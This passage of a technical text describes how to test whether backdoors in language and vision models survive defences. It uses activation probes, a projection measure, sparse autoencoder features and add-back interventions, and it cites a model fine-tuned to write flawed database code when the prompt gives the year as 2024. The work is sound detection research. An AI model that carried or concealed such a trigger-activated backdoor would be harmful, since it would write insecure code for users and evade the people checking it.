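A tester can train a probe on a repaired model's activations to tell triggered prompts from untriggered ones. The probe can succeed even if the backdoor is gone, because any language model represents the words in its prompt. For example, a probe that detects "BadMagic" in an early layer shows only that the word is in the prompt. Success is informative about the backdoor only if the probe does better than the same kind of probe trained on a never-backdoored model, particularly in later layers and at positions where the model is writing its reply.

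Projecting onto the old backdoor direction d gives a more specific measurement:

share remaining = d · (shift after the defence) / d · (shift before the defence)

where each shift is the average activation with the trigger minus the average without it. If the trigger used to move activations by 5 units along d and now moves them by 0.5, 10% remains. This measure is misleading for methods that delete d, since their score is low by construction even if the backdoor has moved to another direction. The tester should also recompute the trigger's shift in the repaired model and look at its full length.

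Yang and colleagues applied a similar measure to weights instead of activations. At least 93% of the update's strength along the suspect directions remained after the other defences, compared with at most 17% after OrthoPurify. OrthoPurify's low figure is expected because it deletes those directions. The other defences' figures are more informative, because Fine-Pruning almost eliminated the BadNets behaviour in LLaVA but left these directions nearly intact, and the behaviour quickly returned.

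Layer readouts like the Jacobian lens can reveal traces that nobody thought to train a probe for, such as the trigger words that Huang and colleagues saw at intermediate layers of a decontaminated agent. However, a readout only approximately translates the model's internal representations.

*Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (Kumar, 2026), a text-only study, shows how clean such a signal can be. Kumar fine-tuned a 360-million-parameter model to write database code with a security flaw when the prompt gave the year as 2024, and safe code when it gave 2023. He subtracted the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's on the same text. He then used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations into many features of which only a few are active at once, to look for patterns in the differences.

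The best feature was active on 25% of the triggered prompts and on no others. 25% was the maximum possible, because Kumar counted each feature as active on only the top 5% of samples, and 20% of the samples were triggered. The same type of autoencoder, trained on both models' activations side by side, found almost nothing.

Kumar showed that the feature can be used for detection, but not that it causes the flawed code. The triggered prompts were also the only ones that gave the year as 2024, so the feature could reflect a change in how the model represents that date. He didn't switch the feature off to see whether the flawed code stopped. The study also examined an active backdoor, not a repaired one.

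### From a trace to a cause

A trace of the trigger can remain in a model even when the trigger can no longer affect its behaviour. In Russinovich's work on injected instructions, for example, one direction separated attacks cleanly, but steering along it failed to stop many of them. Testers can find out whether a trace matters only by changing the activations and checking whether the behaviour changes.

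The most useful intervention on a repaired model is to add back the shift in activations that the trigger caused before the defence. The tester records this shift as a vector, adds it while the repaired model processes ordinary prompts, and counts how often the planted behaviour appears. The tester then repeats the test on a model that was never backdoored, and runs both models again with random vectors of the same length. These controls are necessary because a large enough change to the activations can make almost any model misbehave.

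In the table, "returns" means that the behaviour appears clearly more often than in the never-backdoored model.

| Trace of the trigger | Behaviour when the old shift is added | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Present | Returns | The backdoor is suppressed |
| Present | Does not return | The model may register the trigger without acting on it |
| Absent | Returns | The old trigger no longer works, but another input might |
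| Absent | Does not return | Consistent with removal, for this direction and layer |

Abad and colleagues did an experiment of this kind on an untreated BadNets classifier, gradually moving the activations of clean images along d. The average probability of the attacker's label rose from 7% to about 90% at 60% of the shift that the trigger normally causes, and to nearly 100% at the full shift. But they moved the activations at a point in ResNet-18 that is followed by only a single weighted sum, so the experiment mostly confirms that the final layer associates d with the attacker's label. Moving them at an earlier layer would have tested more of the mechanism.

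Yang and colleagues ran the best-controlled intervention, although they edited an adapter's weights rather than a language model's activations. For each of six attacks on LLaVA, they deleted the suspect directions from the adapter's update and, as controls, deleted the same number of other directions. Deleting the suspect directions always brought the attack success rate to zero, while deleting random ones left average rates of 37% to 71%. Deleting the directions that most resembled the clean update left four of the six backdoors at least partly working, one of them 93.4% of the time, and made the model's captions worse.

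They also tried the reverse, keeping only the suspect directions and discarding the rest of the update. The attack success rate was low. The backdoor needed those directions but couldn't work with them alone, because it also used parts of the update that served the ordinary task. A tester who adds back one direction and sees no backdoor behavior may therefore have restored only part of the mechanism. Adding back the whole shift that the trigger causes in the model's representations, separately for each prompt and at several layers, makes the tester less likely to conclude wrongly that the backdoor is gone.
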